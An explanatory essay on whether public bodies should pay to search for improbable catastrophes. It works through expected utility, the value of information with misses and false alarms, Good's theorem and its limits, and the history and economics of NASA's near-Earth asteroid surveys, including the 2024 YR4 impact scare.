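# Whether to spend resources searching for improbable catastrophes

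## The question and the argument for searching

Public bodies sometimes have to decide whether to spend money looking for a disaster that probably does not exist. Suppose a health ministry can use the last of its budget either to open rural clinics that will certainly save 500 lives or to pay scientists to look for a threat, such as an undiscovered pathogen, that could kill everyone but probably does not exist. Most people would open the clinics. An agent that weighs each outcome by its probability may choose the search, because a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a smaller loss that is certain. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this is a good reason to search and how much searching it would justify.

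The disagreement uses terms from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Probability here measures how strongly the available evidence supports the belief that something will happen, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), so it depends on what people know at the time. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure at the time, so the test carried a risk in the sense that matters for a decision. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) similarly describes an empty cave as unsafe for someone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it.

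Utility is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A utility-maximiser is an agent that always picks the act with the highest expected utility. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen illustrates the rule with two charities. One saves one person for certain. The other has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, so it saves 10 lives in expectation. A utility-maximiser gives to the second charity, even though the gift will probably save no one.

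Losses work the same way. If a threat has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 deaths.

An agent that counts every death equally will treat this threat like a disaster certain to kill 8,000 people, far more than the 500 the ministry's clinics save.

A catastrophe is a disaster that kills millions of people or more. The threshold varies, and Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reserve "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists cases that a definition limited to extinction would miss, including a nuclear war after which a much smaller population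 lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds, and a permanent worldwide tyranny. She also points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction counts.

### Ignoring, reacting and searching

A public body can ignore unlikely threats, do nothing until someone brings a particular threat to its attention and then react, or search, which means spending money to find out whether a threat exists or how likely it is. Searching is separate from the remedy, which is the action that averts or softens a known threat. For example, a telescope survey may find an asteroid on course for the Earth, and the remedy would be to push it aside.

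Ignoring unlikely threats requires no spending and nearly always turns out well, which makes the policy hard to judge by its results. If a government ignored a hundred unrelated threats, each with a one-in-a-million chance of striking in any given year, it would still have about a 99 per cent chance of getting through a century unharmed. A century without harm would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the policy was wise.

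Societies have learned to handle most hazards, such as earthquakes, car accidents and influenza epidemics, by living through many of them and adjusting their habits and institutions after each. Bostrom calls this approach "unworkable" for existential catastrophes because nobody would be in a position to learn from the first one. He concludes that people need to anticipate new types of threat.

His argument rules out waiting for the disaster itself, though not waiting for a warning. A ministry that took every credible warning seriously might do quite well. But someone has to produce the warnings, and the incentives to do so are weak. Protection from an existential catastrophe is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they have paid, so private actors tend to supply too little of it.

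Some warnings also come by luck. Bostrom reports that Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox with 100 per cent mortality, which also killed half of the vaccinated mice. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. A body that only reacts depends on such accidents and on whoever happens to raise an alarm.

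### The argument in premises

The case for searching has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.
2. No possible threat has a probability of exactly zero.
3. Some possible threats would bring enormous losses.
4. A search can lead to someone averting such a loss.
5. Therefore some searches are worth their cost.

Governments already act on something close to premise 1. Shulman and Thornley describe how US agencies find out what citizens will pay to reduce their risk of dying by a small amount, often around 1 in 10,000, and use this to calculate the value of saving one life in expectation. The agencies then use that value to decide on transport and environmental rules. Much smaller probabilities can matter in ordinary life too. The forum essay *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of voting. One vote may have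 only about a one-in-a-million chance of deciding a large election, yet a voter who counts the benefit to the whole population can value that chance at thousands of dollars.

Critics of premise 1 think the rule fails when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous. Their standard example is Pascal's mugging. In the version in LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill an unimaginable number of people. Some critics would replace the rule with one that ignores any outcome below a threshold probability. Supporters of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved the harm, also attack premise 1, because their rules can settle a case without calculating expected utility.

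Premise 2 rests on the limits of evidence. People have been wrong about what is possible, and an agent that starts from a probability of exactly zero can never revise it, because multiplying zero by any amount of new evidence still gives zero. Kosonen describes an opposing view, in which the agent first sets aside whatever it knows will not happen and only then maximises expected utility, so a threat it knows to be unreal gets a probability of zero. Even if the premise is true, "more than zero" covers both one in a million and one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, the threat to 8 billion people has an expected toll of 0.008 deaths, which is too low to justify a ministry closing a clinic. The argument therefore needs an actual estimate of the probability, which is hard to get for an event that has never happened.

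Few people would deny premise 3 when the victims are already alive. People disagree about how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a disaster that leaves survivors. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second would prevent the rest of human history.

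Greaves notes that some theories of value do not support Parfit's judgement. "Person-affecting" views assess an outcome by what it does to particular people, and on some of these views it is unclear how much is lost when future people never exist. A few writers think that humans harm other species so much that early human extinction would be an improvement. Bounded utility, a scale of value with a ceiling and a floor, is a different objection to premise 3, because it limits how much any loss can count, however many people die.

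Premise 4 requires the scientists to find the threat, the ministry to believe them, and a remedy to exist and work. Suppose the search has a one-in-two chance of finding the pathogen if it exists, and a remedy would then succeed one time in ten. The expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 400, and the clinics become the better choice. Sceptics about premise 4 add that searches produce false alarms and that governments may do harm in response to them. Bostrom favours studying these risks, but he warns that officials could use speculative dangers to justify oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and that clumsy efforts at foresight could raise the total risk. He also expects that new research money would tend to flow to minor risks that are easy to study within existing disciplines.

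So the conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises. They show that a search can have some expected benefit, but the conclusion holds only if that benefit exceeds the cost, including whatever else the money would have bought.

### The modest and the extreme conclusion

The claim that searching is worthwhile can mean that some resources should go to searching for improbable catastrophes (the modest conclusion) or that nearly all resources should (the extreme conclusion).

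Shulman and Thornley make a case for spending to prevent catastrophes that is modest in this sense and does not depend on future generations. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total by 7 per cent a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade. The benefit is still $646 billion, which exceeds the cost. About 80 per cent of it, measured in years of American life, would go to people already alive.

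The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking the reader to picture an enormous set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their own cautious assumptions, the package costs more than it is worth if the true figure is below about one in 1,600. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, and with less cautious assumptions throughout, they put the benefits at over 20 times the cost.

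The package is also only partly a search. The clearest example of searching in it is a proposed Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for changes in the frequency of biological agents. The observatory would cost about $122 billion over ten years, out of roughly $320 billion in their itemised estimate. Much of the rest would pay for protection against well-known dangers. The calculation is good evidence that a small reduction in a catastrophic risk can be worth buying at the prices governments already pay for safety, but it does not settle whether looking for unknown or very unlikely threats is a good way to buy it.

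The extreme conclusion depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That leaves room for 10 million billion lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or one part in a hundred million, would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. The clinics could never do as much good by that measure, and neither could most of what a government does. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He also thinks that studying such risks may be very valuable. The extreme conclusion about searching further requires that searching reduce the risk more per dollar than alternatives such as building refuges for survivors.

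Shulman and Thornley say that reasoning of this kind "overshoots". A government that followed it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to achieve minuscule reductions in risk, and it would lose the support of most of its citizens. This is a strong objection to the extreme conclusion as public policy, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is mistaken, and a private donor or an artificial agent would not need voters' support. The modest conclusion can be defended without this reasoning, on the basis of the lives of people alive today and probabilities nearer to one in a thousand than to one in a hundred million.

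An agent can care a great deal about unlikely events without being willing to pay for information about them. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson and Steiner study a utility-maximiser whose choice affects how something, such as an investor's wealth, grows over a very long period. They show that the best choice generally depends on its outcomes in arbitrarily unlikely circumstances. Yet for one standard type of investor, whose attitude to risking a given share of her wealth stays the same as she gets richer, even perfect information has no value on the scale of growth rates: she would not accept slower long-run growth in exchange for it. The result concerns very long horizons and one measure of value, so it does not settle what a ministry should do with a single year's budget. But a simpler version of the problem does apply to the ministry, which has no reason to pay scientists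 to search if it would stockpile the same medicines whatever they reported.

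## Working out what a search is worth

Decision theorists measure the worth of a search as the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out the calculation in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. He worked out the most a construction company bidding for a government contract should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* likewise treats the benefit of an asteroid-detection programme as the expected value of learning its results.

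### The calculation

Suppose a threat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing and would cause $10 trillion in losses. A remedy costs $2 billion and removes the danger completely. The government wants to minimize its expected losses in dollars, and someone offers it a perfect search, which always finds the threat if it exists and never raises a false alarm. Calculating the value of the search takes four steps.

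1. Find the best act without the search. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is $10 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1 billion. The remedy costs $2 billion, so the government does nothing.
2. Find the best act after each possible result. If the search finds the threat, the government buys the remedy for $2 billion. If the search finds nothing, the government spends nothing and loses nothing.
3. Weight each result by its chance. The government has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying $2 billion and otherwise pays nothing, so its expected cost is $200,000.
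4. Subtract. The search lowers the expected loss from $1 billion to $200,000, so it is worth $999.8 million.

The government should pay up to $999.8 million for a search that will almost certainly find nothing, because the search lets it buy the remedy only when the remedy is needed. Buying the remedy without searching would be a bad purchase because there would nearly always be no threat.

The general formula for the value of information is

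V = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

Here a stands for the available acts, s for the possible states of the world (in the example, threat or no threat) and e for the possible results of the search. P(s | e) is the probability of a state once the agent has seen a result, and U(a, s) is the utility of an act in that state. The first term is the expected utility of searching and then choosing the best act, and the second is the expected utility of choosing without searching.

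### Misses and false alarms

Real searches miss some threats and produce false alarms. The hit rate is the chance of an alarm if the threat is real, and the false alarm rate is the chance of an alarm if it is not.

Suppose the search has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. In a million cases like this one, the threat would be real in 100, and the search would catch 80 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 cases with no threat, so only about 1 alarm in 126 would be real. But a 1 in 126 chance of losing $10 trillion is an expected loss of about $79 billion, so the government should still buy the remedy after an alarm. After an all-clear, the expected loss is about $202 million and the government should do nothing.

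Averaged over all possible results, the government spends about $20 million on remedies and loses $200 million to threats that the search missed. Its expected loss falls from $1 billion to $220 million, which makes the search worth about $780 million.

If the false alarm rate is 50 per cent, only 1 alarm in 6,250 is real. The expected loss after an alarm is then $1.6 billion, less than the price of the remedy, so the government would ignore the alarm and the search would be worth nothing.

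| Search | Chance that an alarm is real | Expected loss after an alarm if nothing is done | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Certain | $10 trillion | $999.8 million |
| 80% hits, 1% false alarms | 1 in 126 | $79 billion | $780 million |
| 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 1 in 1,251 | $8 billion | $600 million |
| 80% hits, 50% false alarms | 1 in 6,250 | $1.6 billion | Nothing |

Weather forecasters use the same reasoning to decide when a warning justifies action. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson describes a user who can pay a fixed cost to avoid a larger loss. The user should pay whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost divided by the loss. One estimate of this ratio for gritting roads is 0.125, so a council should send out the lorries when the chance of ice is above 12.5 per cent. In the $10 trillion example the ratio is 1 in 5,000, so a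 government facing losses on that scale should often act on alarms that are probably false.

The reliability a search needs also depends on how rare the threat is. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives a condition for a warning system to do better than never acting. If r is the cost of the remedy divided by the loss and s is the probability of the threat, then

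hit rate / false alarm rate > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s].

In the example, the right-hand side is just over 2, so a search that catches 80 per cent of threats must have a false alarm rate below about 40 per cent.

If the threat had a probability of one in a million, with the same loss and the same remedy, the hit rate would have to be about 200 times the false alarm rate for the search to be worth anything. The search with 80 per cent hits and 1 per cent false alarms would be worthless, and even a perfect search would be worth only about $10 million. Stephenson shows that as events become rarer, the expected loss depends less on the hit rate and more on the false alarm rate. Scientists can estimate the false alarm rate by running the search on cases they know to be safe, but for a threat that has never occurred, they have no real cases on which to measure the hit rate.

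A government that especially fears the worst outcome may accept more false alarms than this calculation justifies. Stephenson considers a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and causes a loss ten times the cost of protection. A false alarm rate of 8 per cent gives the lowest expected loss. The best rate rises to 23 per cent if the user instead wants to minimise the loss that they have only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding.

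### When a search is worth nothing

If no remedy exists, the government's expected loss in the example is $1 billion whether or not it searches. A search could still be worthwhile if early warning gave scientists time to develop a remedy, but the calculation would then have to include the cost of developing it and the chance of success.

A remedy can also be too expensive. If the search with 80 per cent hits and 1 per cent false alarms raised an alarm, the government would pay up to about $79 billion for the remedy. If the remedy costs more, the government would not buy it whatever the search found.

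At the other extreme, a search is worthless if the remedy is so cheap that the government would buy it even after an all-clear. With the same search, this happens when the remedy costs less than about $202 million. A search can still have value when the government would buy the remedy without one. If the remedy cost $500 million, the government would buy it without searching, because the expected loss is $1 billion. But it would keep the money after an all-clear, which makes the search worth about $295 million. A perfect search always has some value if the remedy costs anything, because its all-clear is completely reliable.

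The imperfect search is worth most, about $790 million, when the remedy costs $1 billion. At that price, a government that has not searched is indifferent between buying the remedy and doing nothing, so it has the most to gain from better evidence.

### Good's theorem

None of these searches has a negative value before its cost is counted. The statistician I. J. Good gave a general proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a racehorse should prefer a probability based on everything known about the race to one based only on the choice of jockey. Good answered that a utility-maximiser expects to do at least as well by making a free observation before choosing as by choosing at once.

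The idea predates Good's note and Howard's paper. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in an unpublished manuscript in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954.

The proof compares one choice with many. An agent that doesn't look has to pick a single act to cover every result it might have seen. An agent that looks can pick a different act for each result. The best act for a given result is at least as good, given that result, as the act that the first agent picked. Since this holds for every result, it also holds for the average. In symbols, if f(a, e) is the expected utility of act a after result e, multiplied by the probability of e, then

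Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e).

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. If each US state had the tax regime that maximized its total income, national income would be at least as high as under a single national regime. The two totals are equal when the same regime is best in every state, just as a search is worthless when the same act is best after every result.

The theorem is about expected outcomes, so a free observation can still mislead the agent. If a government acts on every alarm from the search with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, about 125 of every 126 alarms will be false, and it will waste $2 billion on each false one. It should still expect to lose less than if it had not searched.

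Good's proof also depends on several assumptions, some of which can fail for real searches. One is that the search is free. Ahmed and Salow point out that this means it must take no time and displace no other opportunities, as well as require no money. A government that paid $900 million for the search worth $780 million would lose $120 million in expectation.

The observation must not change the thing observed. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry, using it up before they need it. A laboratory that looked for dangerous viruses by creating them could break this assumption too. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that information can also be harmful because of how other people react to it.

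The agent must also be certain that it will respond rationally to whatever it learns. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who interprets the evidence correctly and then picks the worst act. A more ordinary case is a government that knows public pressure will force it to buy the remedy after any alarm. If the government uses the search with 50 per cent false alarms, it can expect to spend about $1 billion on remedies and still lose $200 million to missed threats. Without searching, its expected loss would be $1 billion, so the search is worth about minus $200 million. This may be the most serious practical limit on the theorem, because public bodies do not always control how they respond to frightening news.

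A more surprising assumption is that the agent can tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions and an observer who can only place the hand to within one position. The observer can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the observer buys the bet on even and loses. The observer loses in the same way wherever the hand points, so it is better not to look. Some philosophers dispute this account of what the observer learns. Ahmed and Salow reply that the theorem cannot be a platitude if it depends on how inexact perception works.

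The theorem can also fail when the agent's situation depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reliable predictor who has put money in one of two boxes, depending on whether she expected the agent to look out of the window before choosing. The agent does better in expectation by not looking. This problem doesn't arise in searches for asteroids, but it could arise with human adversaries, who might plan around what a government is likely to investigate.

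Even when nobody is reacting, the theorem can fail for an agent whose beliefs are too imprecise to give each possibility a single probability, as London and Mohseni (2025) note in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Someone thinking about an unprecedented catastrophe could easily have such beliefs. They still think the theorem applies broadly, and for most searches the main question is whether the information is worth the resources needed to get it.

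### Barrett's model of several threats

The $10 trillion example puts a price on the whole loss, which is hard to do when the loss includes billions of lives. In *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Barrett (2017) notes that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. To avoid choosing among them, he sets a threshold for what counts as a global catastrophe and treats every event beyond it as equally bad. He can then compare remedies by how much they reduce the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar.

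Under this method, the value of research is the most a funder could spend on it without getting less protection per dollar than before. Suppose the best known remedy cuts the annual probability of a catastrophe by one in a million for $10 billion. Researchers then find another that cuts it by two in a million for $12 billion. At the old rate, that cut would have cost $20 billion, so the research was worth up to $8 billion.

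Barrett applies the method to impacts by visible objects, impacts by "dark" comets, and nuclear war. He assumes that visible objects more than a kilometre across hit the Earth about once in 300,000 years. Astronomers have found about 85 per cent of them and none of those is likely to hit in the next century, so he counts only the remaining 15 per cent. Dark comets reflect so little light that telescopes may miss them until they are heading for the Earth. Their frequency is very uncertain, and he allows anything from zero to four times the full rate for visible objects, including those already found. He lets both impact estimates vary by a further factor of two in either direction.

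One remedy, tracking and redirecting asteroids, would cost $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. The other, stockpiling a year's food for 7 billion people, would cost about 70 cents per person per day, or roughly $1,800 billion in total.

| Threat | Central assumption for the annual chance of global catastrophe | Reduction from tracking and redirection | Reduction from food stockpile |
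|---|---|---|---|
| Visible asteroids | 1 in 2 million | 10–90% | 10–90% |
| Dark comets | Between 0 and 1 in 75,000 | None | 10–90% |
| Nuclear war | Most likely 1 in 10,000, at most 1 in 1,000 | None | 10–90% |

Barrett drew values for the uncertain quantities 10,000 times and compared the remedies. When he considered only asteroids and comets, tracking and redirecting them was about 20 times as cost-effective as the stockpile. When he added nuclear war, the stockpile became more than twice as cost-effective as tracking and redirection.

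The stockpile costs 240 times as much as redirection, so it must reduce the total risk by more than 240 times as much to be the better use of money. Counting only asteroids and dark comets, its benefit is about 14 times that of redirection. But the average probability of nuclear war in the model is more than 40 times the two impact risks combined. Including war raises the stockpile's benefit to over 600 times that of redirection, which does nothing about war. An agency responsible only for asteroids could therefore make a sensible choice within its remit and miss the better use of the money.

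Perfect information about the risks and remedies was worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. Including nuclear war made the choice of remedy less certain. The stockpile then had an 80 per cent chance of being the more cost-effective remedy, and redirection had a 20 per cent chance. Without nuclear war, redirection had a 99.9 per cent chance of being the better choice.

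These figures are not directly comparable with the $999.8 million in the earlier example, because Barrett's formula can give some value to research that doesn't change the choice of remedy, while the standard formula gives it none. Barrett also presents the model as an illustration. The value of perfect information is an upper limit on what research could be worth, and no real programme would provide perfect information.

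Barrett lists much that the model leaves out. It omits pandemics, although a food stockpile might help in one, and the latest asteroid surveys, which had often lowered the estimated risks. It treats the threats as independent, so in the model an asteroid impact cannot start a nuclear war. Because it uses a single threshold, it treats a catastrophe that only just qualifies the same as one that is far worse. It also leaves out budget limits and the timing of decisions. Many organisations share responsibility for these risks, and none has both a very large budget and the main purpose of reducing them. The missing budget limit matters a great deal, because a funder that could never spend $1,800 billion on food would gain little from learning that a stockpile of that size was the best buy.

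## A search carried out: dangerous asteroids

Since the 1990s, astronomers have searched on a large scale for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth. This is the most complete search anyone has made for an improbable catastrophe, and NASA, the US space agency, has paid for most of it. The impact of an object about 60 metres across could destroy a city, and one several kilometres across could kill much of humanity.

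### How the search began

Evidence of past impacts was easy to miss. The Moon is covered with craters, but erosion has erased all but the youngest on the Earth. One that survives is Meteor Crater in Arizona, which is just over a kilometre wide. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) attributes it to an iron object about 60 metres across that struck some 50,000 years ago.

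In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out was rich in iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had caused the extinction. About a decade later, geologists identified a buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark scars, some as large as the Earth. After that, few people could dismiss large impacts as events of the distant past.

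The US Congress asked NASA to study the danger from asteroids. The resulting study, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), estimated that an impact large enough to disrupt the global environment happens about once in a million years and could kill a billion people or more. That is an average of about 1,000 deaths a year. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across within ten years.

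As that work progressed, NASA asked a team of specialists whether to look for smaller objects too. In 2003 the team recommended cataloguing 90 per cent of the potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. Congress wrote a similar target into law in 2005, with a deadline of 2020. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in its 2010 report *Defending Planet Earth* that NASA could not meet the deadline, partly because Congress had provided no money for the new target. The council thought that a space telescope and a ground-based telescope together might finish the catalogue by 2022, and that a large ground-based telescope alone could finish it by 2030.

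### From a moving dot to an impact probability

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in a night. An asteroid moves against the background stars between exposures, and software picks out the moving dots. The observatory sends their positions to the Minor Planet Center, an international clearing house, which publishes them so that other observatories can follow up. Astronomers also check old images for faint traces that nobody noticed at the time, which can extend the record of an object's path.

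Each measurement of an asteroid's position gives only its direction in the sky at a particular time. Astronomers use several positions to calculate the best-fitting orbit, the one with the smallest total squared difference between the predicted and measured positions. Every measurement contains some error, so many slightly different orbits also fit. The impact probability is the share of these possible orbits that end in a collision, with better-fitting orbits counting for more.

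Simulation is one way to estimate this share. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) describes simulated copies of the asteroid 2024 YR4, each on a slightly different orbit. Of roughly 10,000 copies, 410 hit the Moon in 2032, which gives a probability of about 4.1 per cent. Astronomers knew the plane of the orbit well but were less sure how far along the orbit the asteroid would be, so its possible positions formed a long, thin line.

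This geometry explains why an impact probability often rises before it falls to almost nothing. Suppose the possible positions are spread evenly along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and the Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies somewhere on it. The probability of an impact is 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres, the probability rises to 3 per cent if the Earth is still on the line and falls to zero if it is not.

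Before the impact probability of 2024 YR4 peaked, Paul Chodas, who directs NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, said that it would probably go up and then rapidly fall to zero (Michigan Public, 2025). Expecting a rise is not a reason to raise the probability at once, because the smaller chance of a larger fall balances it. Suppose the probability is 1 per cent, and each night's observations rule out a tenth of the line of positions the asteroid might occupy. There is a 90 per cent chance that the Earth is on the part that remains and the probability rises to about 1.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that the Earth is on the part ruled out and the probability falls to zero. The average of the two outcomes is still 1 per cent. An asteroid that starts at 1 per cent has only about a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 3 per cent.

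### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observatories in Arizona, Japan and Australia took further measurements within hours. Monitoring centres soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to severely damage a region but not the whole world.

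On 27 January 2025 the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1 per cent, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observatories and orbit specialists, issues a warning. The asteroid also reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its likely severity. The estimates below come from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032*.

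| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

NASA's estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth reached 3.1 per cent, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

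The closest precedent was in 2004, when astronomers gave Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, an almost 3 per cent chance of hitting Earth. That alert lasted only a few days because they found the asteroid in images taken three months before its discovery. The earliest image of 2024 YR4 was only two days older than the discovery, so astronomers had to wait for new measurements while the asteroid receded and faded. A full moon stopped observations for about a week in February. By the time they resumed, only large telescopes could observe it well enough, and their measurements in the second half of the month ruled out the impact.

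In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, slides from before the estimated probability of impact peaked, Farnocchia (2025) simulated how the estimate might change before the asteroid faded from view in April. It was likely to fall below 0.1 per cent, but in the worst case it would exceed 20 per cent. The asteroid would not be visible from the ground again until 2028. In the worst case, governments might have had to choose between starting work on a deflection mission at once and waiting until 2028 for better data, when they would have had about four years left to act.

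The asteroid still had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon, where an impact could have thrown up debris that endangered satellites. In February 2026 astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to measure its position again. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the old and new estimates of where the asteroid would cross an imaginary plane through the Earth. Along one axis of that plane, the old estimate was 269,000 kilometres from the Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. The asteroid would hit the Moon if it crossed between 257,870 and 260,500 kilometres. A bell curve with the old estimate's centre and spread has about 4.2 per cent of its area in this range, close to the official probability.

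The new estimate was 280,610 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 720 kilometres. The edge of the danger range was now about 28 standard deviations away, which ruled out an impact with the Moon. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. de Wit and colleagues also ruled out any impact with the Earth over the next 100 years. NASA (2026) explained that the prediction had become more precise, but the asteroid's path had not shifted.

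### Costs and expected deaths

To estimate the benefit of a larger search, NASA's 2003 team sorted near-Earth objects by size. For each size, it multiplied the expected number of impacts a year by the number of people an impact would kill. It estimated, for example, that objects about 2 kilometres across hit Earth once every 5.6 million years, and assumed that each impact would kill 20 per cent of the world's 6 billion people. That gives a little over 210 deaths a year on average.

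The team estimated that, if no one had searched for them, asteroids of all sizes would kill an average of 1,011 people a year through global environmental effects and 61 through blasts on land. Tsunamis would affect another 182 people a year, but most of them would probably escape, so the team treated this number as a proxy for property damage. No actual year would resemble these averages. The team calculated that a blast on land kills more than 10,000 people only about once in 3,400 years.

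The estimate of deaths from global effects ranges from 322 to 3,065 a year, mainly because nobody knows how large an impact must be to disrupt the world's climate. The cost-benefit case holds despite much of this uncertainty. The team expected the existing surveys to reduce annual deaths from all causes to about 293 by 2008, with a range from 81 to 1,105. A new search costing between $236 million and $397 million would then reduce them to fewer than 30. The team valued each life at $1.6 million, a world average it calculated by scaling down the US figure by income. At that value, the reduction would be worth about $420 million a year. If only a tenth of the people in the path of a tsunami died, which the team thought plausible, the reduction would still be worth about $220 million a year in lives alone.

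NASA commissioned *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017), which used newer surveys and better models of impact damage.

| | 2003 study | 2017 update |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Earth objects over 1 km | About 1,100 | About 934 |
| Expected casualties a year before the new search | About 293 (in 2008) | About 180 (in 2023) |
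| Expected casualties a year after it | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 80 |
| Cost of the new search | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |
| Duration | 7–20 years | 9–25 years |
| Main source of the risk before the new search | Tsunamis (53%) | Global climate effects (95%) |

The National Research Council's 2010 estimate was lower than either, at 91 deaths a year, compared with about 1.2 million from traffic accidents.

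The last row of the table affects the case for the 140-metre target. In the 2003 study, impacts too small to affect the global climate accounted for about 200 of the 293 expected casualties. In the 2017 update, they accounted for about 10 of 180. Most of the benefit now comes from finding the few remaining large objects, which a telescope built to find 140-metre objects would also detect. Stokes and colleagues put the cost of the remaining risk at $757 million a year. Preventing 100 of the 180 expected casualties would be worth about $420 million a year, so the search would repay its cost within two to five years of completion. The case for the search is still good, though weaker than it looked in 2003.

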